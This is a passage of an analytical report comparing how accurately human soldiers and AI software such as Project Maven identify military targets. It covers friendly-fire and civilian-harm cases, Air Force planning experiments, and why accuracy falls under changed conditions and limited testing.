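In *Problems in Helicopter Gunnery*, Haverland and Maxey (1978) tested 20 US Army helicopter crewmen on scale models of five armoured vehicles. The crewmen viewed each model from five sides through an attack helicopter's 13-power gunsight, at distances scaled to match 3,000 and 4,000 metres. They had to say whether the vehicle was friendly or a threat, and then name it.

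Before training, the crewmen sorted friend from threat correctly between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on the vehicle. They named the vehicle correctly between 48% and 77% of the time. After fairly brief training, both scores rose to almost 100%. Which side of the vehicle they saw affected their scores, but the extra 1,000 metres made no significant difference.

Even the lower figures probably overstate how well the crewmen would perform in the field. Haverland and Maxey call the viewing conditions relatively ideal and list what was missing, including camouflage, vibration, haze and partly hidden vehicles. The near-perfect scores after training also come from a test with a handful of vehicles that the crewmen had just studied.

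Dyer and O'Kane, in *CVIPlus*, ran three experiments with 24, 35 and 67 soldiers, using thermal images, which show heat instead of visible light. The soldiers tried to identify the vehicle in each image from a list of 14 military vehicles, before and after training on six or eight of them. Their scores on thermal images rose by an average of 34 percentage points for the trained vehicles and by 6 points for the others. In two of the experiments, average response time to the thermal images fell from 15 seconds to under 8.

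So people, like the radar networks, do much better on vehicles they have studied, but armies don't always provide that training. Dyer and O'Kane say the US Army fielded thermal sights for anti-tank weapons in the 1970s without materials to teach soldiers what vehicles look like through them. They partly blame inadequate training for the nighttime friendly-fire incidents in the 1991 Gulf War.

Every vehicle in both studies was military, so the scores don't show how often a soldier takes a family car for a military vehicle.

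### Friendly fire and misidentified civilians

Friendly fire is the best-documented kind of misidentification in war, because an army usually knows how its own soldiers died. By the Pentagon's count, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle in the 1991 Gulf War, or about 24%. In the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, it accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military.

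These percentages are shares of casualties, so they rise when the enemy inflicts fewer casualties and are poor measures of how often soldiers misidentify targets. If the other 90 casualties in 2003 had been 900, the same 19 would have made up only 2% of the total, though American troops would have made as many mistakes. Not every case was purely human error. In one of CNA's examples from 2003, a Patriot air defence system misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile, and its operator failed to check.

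Most of the systematic evidence on misidentified civilians comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA who spent years studying civilian casualties for the US military. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In most of the rest, the troops attacked a real target and also hit civilians nearby. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis report that Lewis wrote for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, calls misidentification the primary cause.

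The finding surprised the military. According to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were near valid targets, and the precautions they introduced between 2006 and 2008 failed partly for that reason. CNA has now analysed about 2,000 incidents from several wars. Lewis and Ilachinski divide the misidentifications into two kinds. In a misperception, troops judge civilians to be a threat from their appearance or behaviour, as with the girls cutting grass with sickles. In a misassociation, troops attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong person or place. For example, a drone crew loses a fighter's car among others, then follows a civilian's car by mistake. A better vehicle classifier might not prevent the second kind of error, because it would correctly identify both vehicles as cars.

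This is strong evidence that misidentification is a major cause of civilian deaths, because the analysts used operational records and the military had no obvious reason to want the result. But the findings are not independent, since Lewis contributed to all of them. "About half" is also a share of the attacks that harmed civilians, not of all attacks. To use invented numbers, if a force made 1,000 attacks and 20 harmed civilians, 10 of them through misidentification, then misidentification would account for half of the harmful attacks but 1% of all attacks.

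### A pickup in Somalia and a car in Kabul

On 1 April 2018, Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam were travelling to visit Luul's brother in rural Somalia. They had caught a ride with some men in a maroon Toyota pickup, which a US Special Operations task force was watching on live drone video. The Intercept, an American news site, later obtained the military's investigation and interviewed the family.

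The Americans recorded each time an "ADM", or adult male, got in or out of the truck, and they argued about how many people were inside. They had spent months preparing to attack their targets but rushed on the day. After the first missile hit, they saw what they took to be one survivor running from the truck, and seconds later they fired again. The survivor was Luul, who had Mariam with her. Nobody in the operations centre had recognised that any of the passengers was a woman or a child. The Intercept writes that the child's presence should have stopped the attack.

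The next day the military announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. Its investigator soon concluded that the strike had killed a woman and a child, but U.S. Africa Command (2019) did not publicly acknowledge their deaths until a year later. Members of the strike cell told the investigator that they considered themselves inexperienced. The strike took place under rules of engagement that the Trump administration had loosened. The investigator nevertheless found that the strike cell had followed those rules and that nothing in its procedures had caused the mistake.

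The Kabul strike went wrong in a different way, because US forces misinterpreted what they saw. On 29 August 2021, the day before the last American troops left Afghanistan, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at Kabul airport, and US forces expected another attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla and followed one around the city for about eight hours. They watched its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, make stops and load containers, and inferred that he was preparing a bomb. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers appear to have held water.

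*Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2023) notes that the Air Force Inspector General later concluded that a lack of high-resolution video had played a role. But the Americans had recognised the car correctly and were wrong about who was driving it and what he was carrying. In Somalia, the team misread a woman's appearance and a small child, both of which a sharper image might have made clear. Software that only labelled Luul a "person" would have been right but would not have protected her, though software that detected a second, smaller person might have given the team a reason to stop.

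Lewis and Ilachinski examine a civilian harm incident in Afghanistan and argue that AI tools could have helped address its root causes and possibly prevented it. Their proposals include alerts when new people enter the target area or when a drone has started following the wrong vehicle. These ideas are plausible, but an argument from hindsight doesn't show how often such alerts would be false or how operators would respond.

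### How people reach the wrong answer

Confirmation bias, which is closely related to the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin describes, leads people to read even neutral or contrary evidence as support for what they already believe. The Intercept found strong signs of it in the Somalia investigation. CNA describes a friendly-fire case that shows how it can work. In March 2003, two American A-10 pilots near Basra noticed something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was one of the panels that allied vehicles carried to prevent friendly fire. They asked their controller, who said no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, the kind of target they expected to find. They attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

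The pilots spotted the right clue and asked the right question, but wrong information from the controller and their own expectations led them to treat the clue as evidence for an attack. A reliable record of where the British were would have helped them much more than better eyesight.

Information also gets lost between people who look at the same video, so a strike can hit civilians even when some analysts have identified them correctly. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours while image analysts elsewhere studied the footage. The analysts reported children, but the drone crew described the group as more threatening to the troops on the ground, who never learned about the children and called in helicopters. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women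 often wear. CNA counts 23 civilian casualties.

Time pressure makes such errors more likely. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone in northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an American surveillance plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the F-15s didn't know. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that people under time pressure often fail to weigh all the relevant information. It also mentions fatigue as a weakness of human pilots but doesn't estimate how many errors fatigue causes. More time doesn't always prevent errors, since the Americans in Uruzgan and Kabul had hours to change their minds.

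Equipment and local knowledge also affect how often operators misidentify targets. Infrared cameras make colours hard to distinguish, so operators can miss a red cross on a roof. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis recommends long-range optics to help soldiers tell a long-handled tool from a gun. Soldiers sometimes misread behaviour they caused themselves. At checkpoints, troops shone green lasers at approaching cars to warn them off. Some drivers took green to mean "go", and the troops then fired on them for not stopping.

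### Why there is no single human error rate

Almost all the field evidence comes from attacks that somebody investigated because they went wrong. To calculate an error rate, researchers would also need data on attacks against actual enemies and on cases where soldiers correctly held their fire. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road and suspected a bomb. The crew moved to get a better view, saw that the two were children, and did not fire. Decisions like that leave no casualties to investigate, and a comparison that left them out would make people look worse at identifying targets than they are.

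Unrecorded errors make human analysts and operators look more accurate than they are. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that reliable figures on civilian casualties in Afghanistan existed only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon review of civilian casualties resulting from United States operations* describes a 2018 Joint Staff study which concluded that the process for identifying targets did not increase the risk to civilians. Two members of the study group disagreed, pointing out that the study relied on interviews, which are unlikely to reveal misidentifications because the people who make them generally don't know it.

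Even a count of all strikes doesn't solve this problem. U.S. Africa Command reported 110 airstrikes in Somalia from the start of 2017 to early April 2019. It had just admitted killing civilians in one of them, a rate of less than 1%. But for a year the command had publicly listed that strike as having killed no civilians, so the low rate may reflect what it had discovered more than how often its forces were right.

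The rate would also change with the circumstances. After commanders in Afghanistan changed their guidance and training in 2009, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, and the share of operations that harmed civilians also fell where analysts could measure it. Lewis and Ilachinski warn that this share depends on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation, so a higher rate in one war than another does not necessarily mean that the troops performed worse. Even in Haverland and Maxey's much simpler test, a machine that named 85% of the vehicles correctly would have done better than the crewmen before their training and worse than them after it.

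## What have direct comparisons between machines and people found?

A direct comparison gives software and people the same task and scores them the same way. The US military has described several, mostly in talks, interviews and press releases. People working alone scored higher at recognising targets than software working alone, but giving people the software saved a lot of time. In one experiment on drawing up strike plans, the best software was faster than people and produced better plans.

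### Satellite images and the 18th Airborne Corps

In late 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers look for targets in satellite images, check them and fire at practice targets. Their software came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021) describes the October 2021 round, which covered thousands of potential targets over about 7,200 square kilometres.

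On 28 October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's AI targeting work, described a recent test at an online event. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the software alone had a precision of 44% and people alone about 85%. When the software showed analysts where to look, they exceeded 95%. The job took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320.

The three percentages may not all measure precision, the share of reported targets that are real. The magazine uses that word for the first two, but O'Callaghan described the third as "our capabilities to identify what to look for", which could equally mean recall, the share of real targets found.

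If he meant precision, the software might have reported 100 objects, of which 44 were real targets. An analyst who kept 42 of those targets and wrongly kept 2 of the other 56 objects would end up with 44 reports, 95% of them correct. This fits O'Callaghan's account, in which the analyst now checks what the computer has found instead of searching 700 square kilometres. The 95% figure doesn't account for targets that the software never reported. The analyst and the software together would have found 70% of the targets if the area held 60, but 21% if it held 200.

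He more likely meant precision than recall. If he meant recall, the software found 44 of every 100 targets and the analysts, with its help, found 95. They would have had to find the other 51 in places where the software had reported nothing, which is hard to do without searching the whole area. If he meant precision, nobody outside the corps knows whether analysts who relied on the software missed more targets than analysts who searched without it.

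The analysts with software scored higher in about a fifth of the time, which makes the result more impressive. It would have been useful to also score the unaided analysts after one hour, because in a war they may not get five. It would also help to know whether the same analysts went through the same images twice, since they would already have known the images the second time.

The magazine's account doesn't give the number of images, targets or analysts, and the corps does not appear to have published a report of the test. Those numbers matter because in a small test the difference could easily be luck. If the people working alone reported 20 objects, 85% means 17 were right and 95% means 19.

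It is also unclear who set the correct answers. The organisers of an exercise can know where they put the practice targets. But the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes soldiers refining one of the corps's satellite targeting tools by accepting or rejecting its detections. If the corps also used analysts' judgements as the correct answers in the test, the software could not have beaten the analysts, because every disagreement would have counted as the software's mistake.

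Despite these gaps, the test suggests that software can be useful even when it is wrong more than half the time. It apparently made analysts faster and more accurate because they rejected most of its errors, and the gain depends on their continuing to do so. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, Kraus (2026) mentions an officer who described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An analyst who accepted all 100 reports in the example above would be right 44% of the time.

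### Tracing the 60% and the 84%

A second pair of figures comes from Manson's reporting for Bloomberg. The presenter of the podcast episode *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024) says that people at the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time and Maven closer to 60%. Unnamed experts told Manson that Maven's figure could drop to 30% when the image showed snow or cloud, or when the software was looking for a new type of object. The episode doesn't identify the test that produced the figures or give its date.

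Retellings have applied the figures to a broader range of targets. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's reporting, applies them to "objects" in general. A score on tanks is weak evidence of performance on trucks, which look much more like civilian vehicles.

"Identify a tank 84% of the time" most naturally means recognising 84 of every 100 tanks, which is recall. If so, the figures don't measure how often the soldiers or Maven would mistake a tractor for a tank.

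The software's scores of 44% and 60% may not be comparable. If 44% was precision and 60% was recall, they measure different things and don't show whether the software improved. The two sets of figures may even come from the same test, since the human scores are both about 85% and come from the same corps.

There is no human score for the bad weather in which Maven scored 30%. People may have scored their 84% in good weather, so comparing the two figures would be unfair. Cloud that hides a tank from the software in an ordinary photograph also hides it from an analyst. Software can also be adapted. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study based on interviews with people who built and used the system, describes how soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

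### Early errors and a shepherd

Maven's first users, special operations troops in Somalia, received the software at the end of 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. According to Kraus, more than half of its detections in this early period were wrong. That puts its precision below 50%, similar to the corps's later 44%, but there is no matching figure for people doing the same work. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that the software labelled clouds in Somalia as flying school buses, and that in Afghanistan the next year it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

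The software also sometimes detected people whom human observers missed or were slower to notice. During one American raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. On another occasion, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, but Maven detected him in less than a second when the Americans later ran it on the same video.

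The shepherd case is a fair comparison in one respect, since the analyst and the software had the same video, and 40 seconds can decide whether a civilian lives. However, it is a single case, and people probably remembered it because the analyst was slow. Testing whether Maven is better at noticing shepherds would also require the videos in which an analyst saw somebody at once and Maven didn't. The test should count Maven's false alarms too, because software that often mistakes trees for people may still find a shepherd quickly.

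*Point, click, destroy* also reports that Maven models with "success rates" of 70% in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of jungle instead of dusty ground. The review doesn't define success or say how analysts did in either country. It also reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine long after the Americans began using it to find Russian equipment there. At that rate, an area of 700 square kilometres would produce 7,000 false detections, and an analyst who rejected one every second would need almost two hours to clear them. Precision can't be calculated without the number of correct detections in the same area.

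Some people who worked on Maven make much larger claims. One wrote that the ten Afghans killed in Kabul in August 2021 would be alive if the project's work on drone video had not been delayed, but recognising the car was not the problem in that case. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but by the corps's own figures, the machine by itself was worse.

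### AI and staff as planners

The US Air Force has compared AI with people at a later stage, when staff decide how to attack a target. It calls the experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers build planning tools for a set of invented problems, and the Air Force compares the tools' plans, or "courses of action", with those of human crews. A plan might specify the aircraft, the weapon, the route and the supporting forces.

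The Air Force ran three of these experiments in 2025. It said that in the first, AI made planning seven times faster and made no more mistakes than people did. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) covers the second, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, covers the third.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
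| Task | Match aircraft and weapons to given targets | A wider range of problems, such as moving aircraft to new bases |
| Time, people | About 16 minutes for 3 plans | About 19 minutes |
| Time, AI | About 8 seconds for 10 plans | Under a minute |
| Quality, people | Officially "on par" with the AI | 48% of plans valid |
| Quality, AI | 70% valid for one tool | 97% valid for the best tool |

In DASH-2, the AI produced plans about 400 times as fast as the staff, but some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the series, gave The War Zone the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen without regard to cloud cover (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

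The U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon) gave a more positive account. It said that the software was as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, and that two companies' tools had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, staff would still have to weed out 1,800 bad ones. The department added that a single adjustment would have raised the 70% figure to more than 90%, but it was predicting the result of a rerun after the developers had seen the errors.

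DASH-3 produced the best result for machines in any of these comparisons, 97% against 48% for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained some of the gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant, an enlisted airman, had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the experiment was unclassified, the crews also had to work with stand-ins for their usual networks and data.

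The tools had no military experience either, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered parts of it, but the best software did not. However, the company behind the 97% result had first cleaned all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. The planning time of under a minute apparently excludes that work.

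The comparison also sets the best of several tools against human crews in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The highest of several scores also tends to reflect some luck, so the winning tool might do less well on new problems. Neither account gives the number of plans or the other tools' scores. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and it is unclear from the accounts whether its judges knew which ones came from a machine.

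DASH-3 also doesn't show whether the tools had overcome the weakness that Claude described after DASH-2, which was their failure to keep infrared weapons away from clouds. The simulation couldn't fully include the weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

These problems probably don't account for the whole gap of 49 points. People in real wars are also tired, face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read, so software that retains every page of a briefing would help them. Human planners compared more favorably in an Army trial, in which the 41st Field Artillery Brigade compared its staff's plans with those of CamoGPT, a large language model on a classified network. According to the U.S. Army's summary, the software produced a framework quickly, and the human planners contributed context and creative problem solving.

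In DASH-2 the scenario supplied the targets, and the crews and tools only had to choose how to strike them, so these results don't measure how well either recognizes targets. A plan can have the right aircraft, enough fuel and a suitable weapon, and still be aimed at a bus that somebody misidentified earlier. Even within planning, producing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force team's framework.

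### What newer results add

The Air Force held a larger experiment in May 2026. Two months later, Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a further round that examined the crew's workload and how to get several companies' tools to work together. Neither article reports error rates for people and machines.

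The newer claims about Maven are also mostly about speed and staffing. Probasco found that about 20 soldiers using the Maven Smart System, which displays the detections and helps soldiers act on them, could match the performance of a celebrated American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. That is a large saving in labour, but it doesn't show that either group chose the right targets more often. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 overview from a Washington think tank, states that the system has "improved dramatically" since then and that the United States used it in striking more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, but gives no accuracy figure.

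Maven has very likely improved. Bloomberg reported that the platform went through more than 50 rounds of changes in its first ten months of helping Ukraine, so the 44% from 2021 describes software that the Army has long since replaced. Neither that figure nor the later 60% shows that people still recognise targets better than Maven does. The claim that it has "improved dramatically" doesn't show that Maven has overtaken them either, because it could mean a rise from 60% to 80%, which is below the analysts' 84%, or to 99%, which is above it. The analysts' score may also have changed, now that they work with different tools and images.

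## Why does accuracy fall between the test range and the theatre of war?

Maven's scores dropped in snow and over jungle, and the radar networks' scores dropped in new terrain. Both are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it processes in use. The images, the mix of objects in them, or the meaning of an object can change, and a remedy for one kind of shift may not help with another.

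### Images, mix and meaning

Images change with the weather, the terrain, the sensor and the angle, while the objects and their correct labels stay the same. Less obviously, rougher ground changes how a tank itself looks on radar as well as its background, because part of the tank's echo comes from pulses that bounce between it and the ground before they return. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) simulated this effect in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* and found that leaving varied ground surfaces out of the training images could lower accuracy by more than 4%. The crew can also change the vehicle itself by turning the turret, opening a door or taking off a fuel tank.

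The mix changes if an army tests the launcher-finding software from the earlier example on a range where half the vehicles are launchers and then uses it over a region where 1% are. The share of its reports that are right falls from 95% to 15%, although every single image may look just like those in the test. If nothing else has changed, arithmetic can correct the scores:

corrected odds = odds on the range × (base odds in the region ÷ base odds on the range)

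The test range had equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, and right reports outnumbered wrong ones by 18 to 1. The region has one launcher for every 99 other vehicles, so the corrected odds that a report is right are 18 × 1/99, or about 0.18 to 1, which is the same 15% probability.

To use this formula, somebody has to know the base rate in the region, and the army wanted the software precisely because it didn't know where the launchers were. It can estimate the base rate from the share of vehicles that the software reports. If r is the software's recall (90%) and f its false positive rate (5%), then

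base rate = (share reported − f) / (r − f)

The software reports 585 of the region's 10,000 vehicles, so the estimate is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which gives the correct 1%. But r and f come from the range. If haze raised the false positive rate to 6%, the software would report 684 vehicles and the army would estimate a base rate of 2.2%, more than twice the true figure. Weather and terrain usually change along with traffic in a new region, so an army could seldom rely on this correction alone.

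Changes in what an object signifies are harder still to handle. In one war, fighters bolt machine guns to pickup trucks, and developers label pickups near the front as military vehicles. In the next war, farmers drive the same model to market. If the gun is visible, software can learn to look for it. But if the fighters in the first war often kept it under a tarpaulin, the two sets of pictures may be identical, and sharper images won't help. The Department of Defense's guidance for testers, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), gives the example of a driverless vehicle designed for American roads and then sent to Britain, where the same view of a road calls for driving on the other side. Soldiers can also carry old assumptions into a new war, but a commander can correct them in a briefing, whereas an ordinary classifier needs new labels and more training.

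### The missile test of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well in perfect conditions, with one sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When the developers switched to a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly overhead, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Simpson, although its stated confidence was about 90%.

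The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. Shaya's radar tests suggest that a large change of angle alone could account for much of the drop. The figures are also rough, and Defense One doesn't report how many images the test used, whether "right" meant precision or overall accuracy, or how human analysts did with the same data. Simpson was describing a test, not an operation, although Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions".

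Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. That explains the wrong answers, but the high scores probably have an additional cause. If the program was an ordinary neural classifier, it had to divide its score among the classes it was trained on, even when an image fitted none of them. Training such a network creates a boundary between, say, missiles and trucks. An image that resembles neither can still fall far from the boundary on the missile side, and the farther away it falls, the closer its missile score gets to 1.

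For an operator who relies on the scores, scores that stay high while accuracy falls are worse than a loss of accuracy alone. Suppose the software sends 100 reports, of which 25 are right, and a second analyst checks any report that scores below 80%. If the reports score 90%, the analyst checks none of them, and 75 wrong reports are passed on unchecked, with high scores. If the scores had fallen to about 25% along with the accuracy, the analyst would check all 100. The software would then save no time, but everyone would notice that it had stopped working.

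A false score also distorts the conclusions an operator draws from other evidence, even when the operator reasons correctly. Say the operator notices a detail that is three times as likely to appear if the object is not a missile. If the score is an accurate 25%, that detail should lower the probability of a missile to 10%. If the score is a false 90%, the detail lowers it only to 75%, and the operator may well go ahead.

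Operators who examine every image for themselves would lose less. A stricter threshold might also help if the wrong answers scored a little lower than the right ones, say 88% against 97%. Simpson gave only one confidence figure, so we can't tell whether they did. In any case, the unit couldn't choose the new threshold without correctly labelled images from the second sensor.

### Why testing cannot cover the conditions

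The Air Force caught this failure in a test because somebody thought to try a different sensor from overhead. It is much harder to think of every change that might matter. Even ten conditions, such as cloud, haze and the angle of the sun, with five levels each, give 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each combination once, at one a minute day and night, would take more than 18 years, or about 93 years with an eleventh condition.

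A Department of Defense guidebook lists ten factors under weather alone. It also lists terrain, background clutter, the enemy's actions and friendly forces, and puts the total at "billions to trillions of combinations". If each condition can take five values, 13 conditions produce more than a billion combinations and 18 produce more than a trillion. The guidebook covers systems that act physically, not decision aids, but a decision aid that finds targets depends on sensors that work in the same weather.

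The number of combinations would matter less if testers could draw a fair sample. A random sample of 1,000 cases estimates an average error rate to within about 3 percentage points, whether there are a million combinations or a trillion. But the sample has to contain each condition about as often as it will occur in the war. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that sampling will fail because testers are unlikely to know those proportions, even if no enemy is trying to change them. They wrote the study at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

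Testers of ordinary weapons can often rely on a few well-chosen tests because they can work out what happens in between. Aerospace engineers understand why an aircraft stalls, so they can test it near the limits of its performance and infer that it will fly safely within them. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another study from the same institute, explains why this doesn't work for software whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Its example is an imagined driverless car trained where the ground rises at the edge of the road. The car passes every test of staying on the road, but it has been detecting the rise and not the edge, so it drives off a road beside a cliff. More tests on similar terrain would have made the testers more confident without revealing the fault.

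Porter and colleagues conclude that testers need to know what drives a system's decisions before they can trust results from a limited set of tests. They add that unexpectedly good performance should also worry testers because it shows they have misunderstood the system, whereas soldiers can plan around bad but predictable behaviour.

Developers can use simulation to test the combinations. The Department of Defense says they can run a system's software through trillions of scenarios this way, but warns that methods covering so many cases rely on simplifying assumptions, while the most realistic tests are expensive and cover few cases. A simulation would have revealed the car's failure at the cliff only if it had included a cliff.

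Holland Michel (2021) similarly argues in *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform as well in war as in testing, and that some of their failures will be impossible to anticipate. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates why the unanticipated failures are the dangerous ones. Soldiers know to look out for a camera mistaking trees for civilians if testing has shown that it does. But if an infrared sensor reads a cluster of warm radiators as people, and this never came up in testing, they have no reason to doubt the reading until after the shooting.

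Machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps at the same moment across a whole force, whereas other analysts usually don't repeat one tired analyst's mistake. This point about copies, made by Sparrow and colleagues, is a better reason to treat machines differently than the one Holland Michel gave in UNIDIR's announcement of the report. Holland Michel called autonomous systems "unique" because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", but people also fail in ways nobody foresaw, as when drivers in Afghanistan took a green warning laser to mean "go".

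Testing is still useful, and some automated weapons can be tested. Sparrow and colleagues say that systems which respond to a few simple measurements, as anti-lock brakes do, pose no new testing problem. They add that armed forces already field explosives whose chance of catastrophic failure is below one in a million, which no practical number of trials could confirm. Engineers justify that figure by combining analysis with the tests they can run, but they understand how explosives work much better than they understand neural networks.

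### Synthetic images

Developers can't test everything, so they try to train for more conditions, but they often lack real pictures. A car company can photograph pedestrians from every side, but the US Air Force can't do that with Russian or Chinese missiles. Developers usually substitute synthetic data, meaning computer-generated images.

Simulating radar images has become fast. In 2026 Camus and colleagues produced 21,600 images of the ten MSTAR vehicles in under ten minutes on a single graphics card. Networks trained only on these images reached 86% accuracy on the real ones. Repeating the simulation with 30 different ground surfaces produced 648,000 images in less than four hours, but raised accuracy only to 87%.

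The choice of simulator made a larger difference. In the 2025 study that reached almost 88%, Camus and colleagues first tested two simulators separately, using the same 3D models, materials and training method. One gave 81% on the real images and the other 86%, although both rest on similar physics. Without real images to check against, a developer would not have known which simulator to use. The networks trained on images from both simulators labelled about 20% of the T-72 tanks as T-62s, an error that is serious if an ally uses one of these tanks but harmless if the enemy uses both.

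The same study cites an older method that trained on synthetic images and scored almost 95% on real ones, but 66% in a slightly less favourable test. The 95% came from a dataset whose makers had used detailed records of each real vehicle to match the simulated ones closely. An army could not do this for an enemy vehicle it had never examined.

Recognising 87% or 88% of the vehicles without any real training images is still impressive. This approach would have helped Simpson's developers, who could have simulated the overhead view. But the test used the familiar images of ten known vehicles on flat grass, and the company behind both studies also develops the simulators. More encouragingly, the researchers mention similar results from a blind test with other targets and another radar. According to Zhou and colleagues, real radar images are scarcest for extreme environments and rare targets,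 so developers have the fewest real images to check a simulation against in the conditions where they most need simulation.

### Retraining during a war

Once a war has started, developers can retrain the software on real images from it, as the soldiers and engineers who worked on Maven did when the weather changed. This is the most direct remedy for changed images, and the only one of these remedies that can also deal with a change of meaning. Retraining needs correct labels, though, and labels taken from analysts who accept or reject the software's reports can teach the network the analysts' mistakes. It also comes late, because the software has to work in the new conditions for a while before developers have the images to fix it.

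Retraining also makes earlier test results obsolete. It changes internal numbers that the network uses for every class, so a version that does better in snow may do worse in the desert. In Shaya's experiment with missing angles, for example, adding steep-angle training images of 30 vehicle models made the network worse at identifying the other ten from that angle. A test score therefore applies only to the version tested. In Ukraine, Maven went through a round of changes about every six days. Some rounds may not have changed the recognition software, but a month-long test could easily have produced a score for a version no longer in use.

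Testers can quickly rerun the old test images on each new version to check whether it has lost an earlier skill, but this doesn't test it in the new conditions. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* says the Pentagon can field software faster than it can objectively assess it. The problem is worse for systems that keep learning on their own in the field, though these are not yet widespread. The Department of Defense calls test results for such systems "only a snapshot" and warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning eventually replaces nearly all of the original training.

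### Warnings and limits on use

Another approach is to accept that the software will fail on unfamiliar images and have it pass them to a person. Shaya proposes a simple version that compares the radar's angle with the angles in the training library, which would probably have flagged the overhead images in Simpson's test. More general detectors, such as those used in open-set recognition, catch many but not all unknown objects.

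Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss the farmer's pickup, which looks exactly like the pickups in the training set. It would also miss a change in the mix of images, since each image is ordinary by itself. The detector also doesn't make the targeting software more accurate. If 60% of the images in the first week of a war are unfamiliar, analysts have to examine that 60% themselves, when they are busiest.

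Armed forces can also restrict where and how they use the software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle management programmes, argues for starting with narrow uses, where operators still have "a fairly good intuition" for what the answer should look like and can check it. Ukrainian drone makers told Military Times that they always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. That rule stops a wrong label from automatically causing a strike, but it protects civilians only when the operator can see the target well enough to recognise the error.

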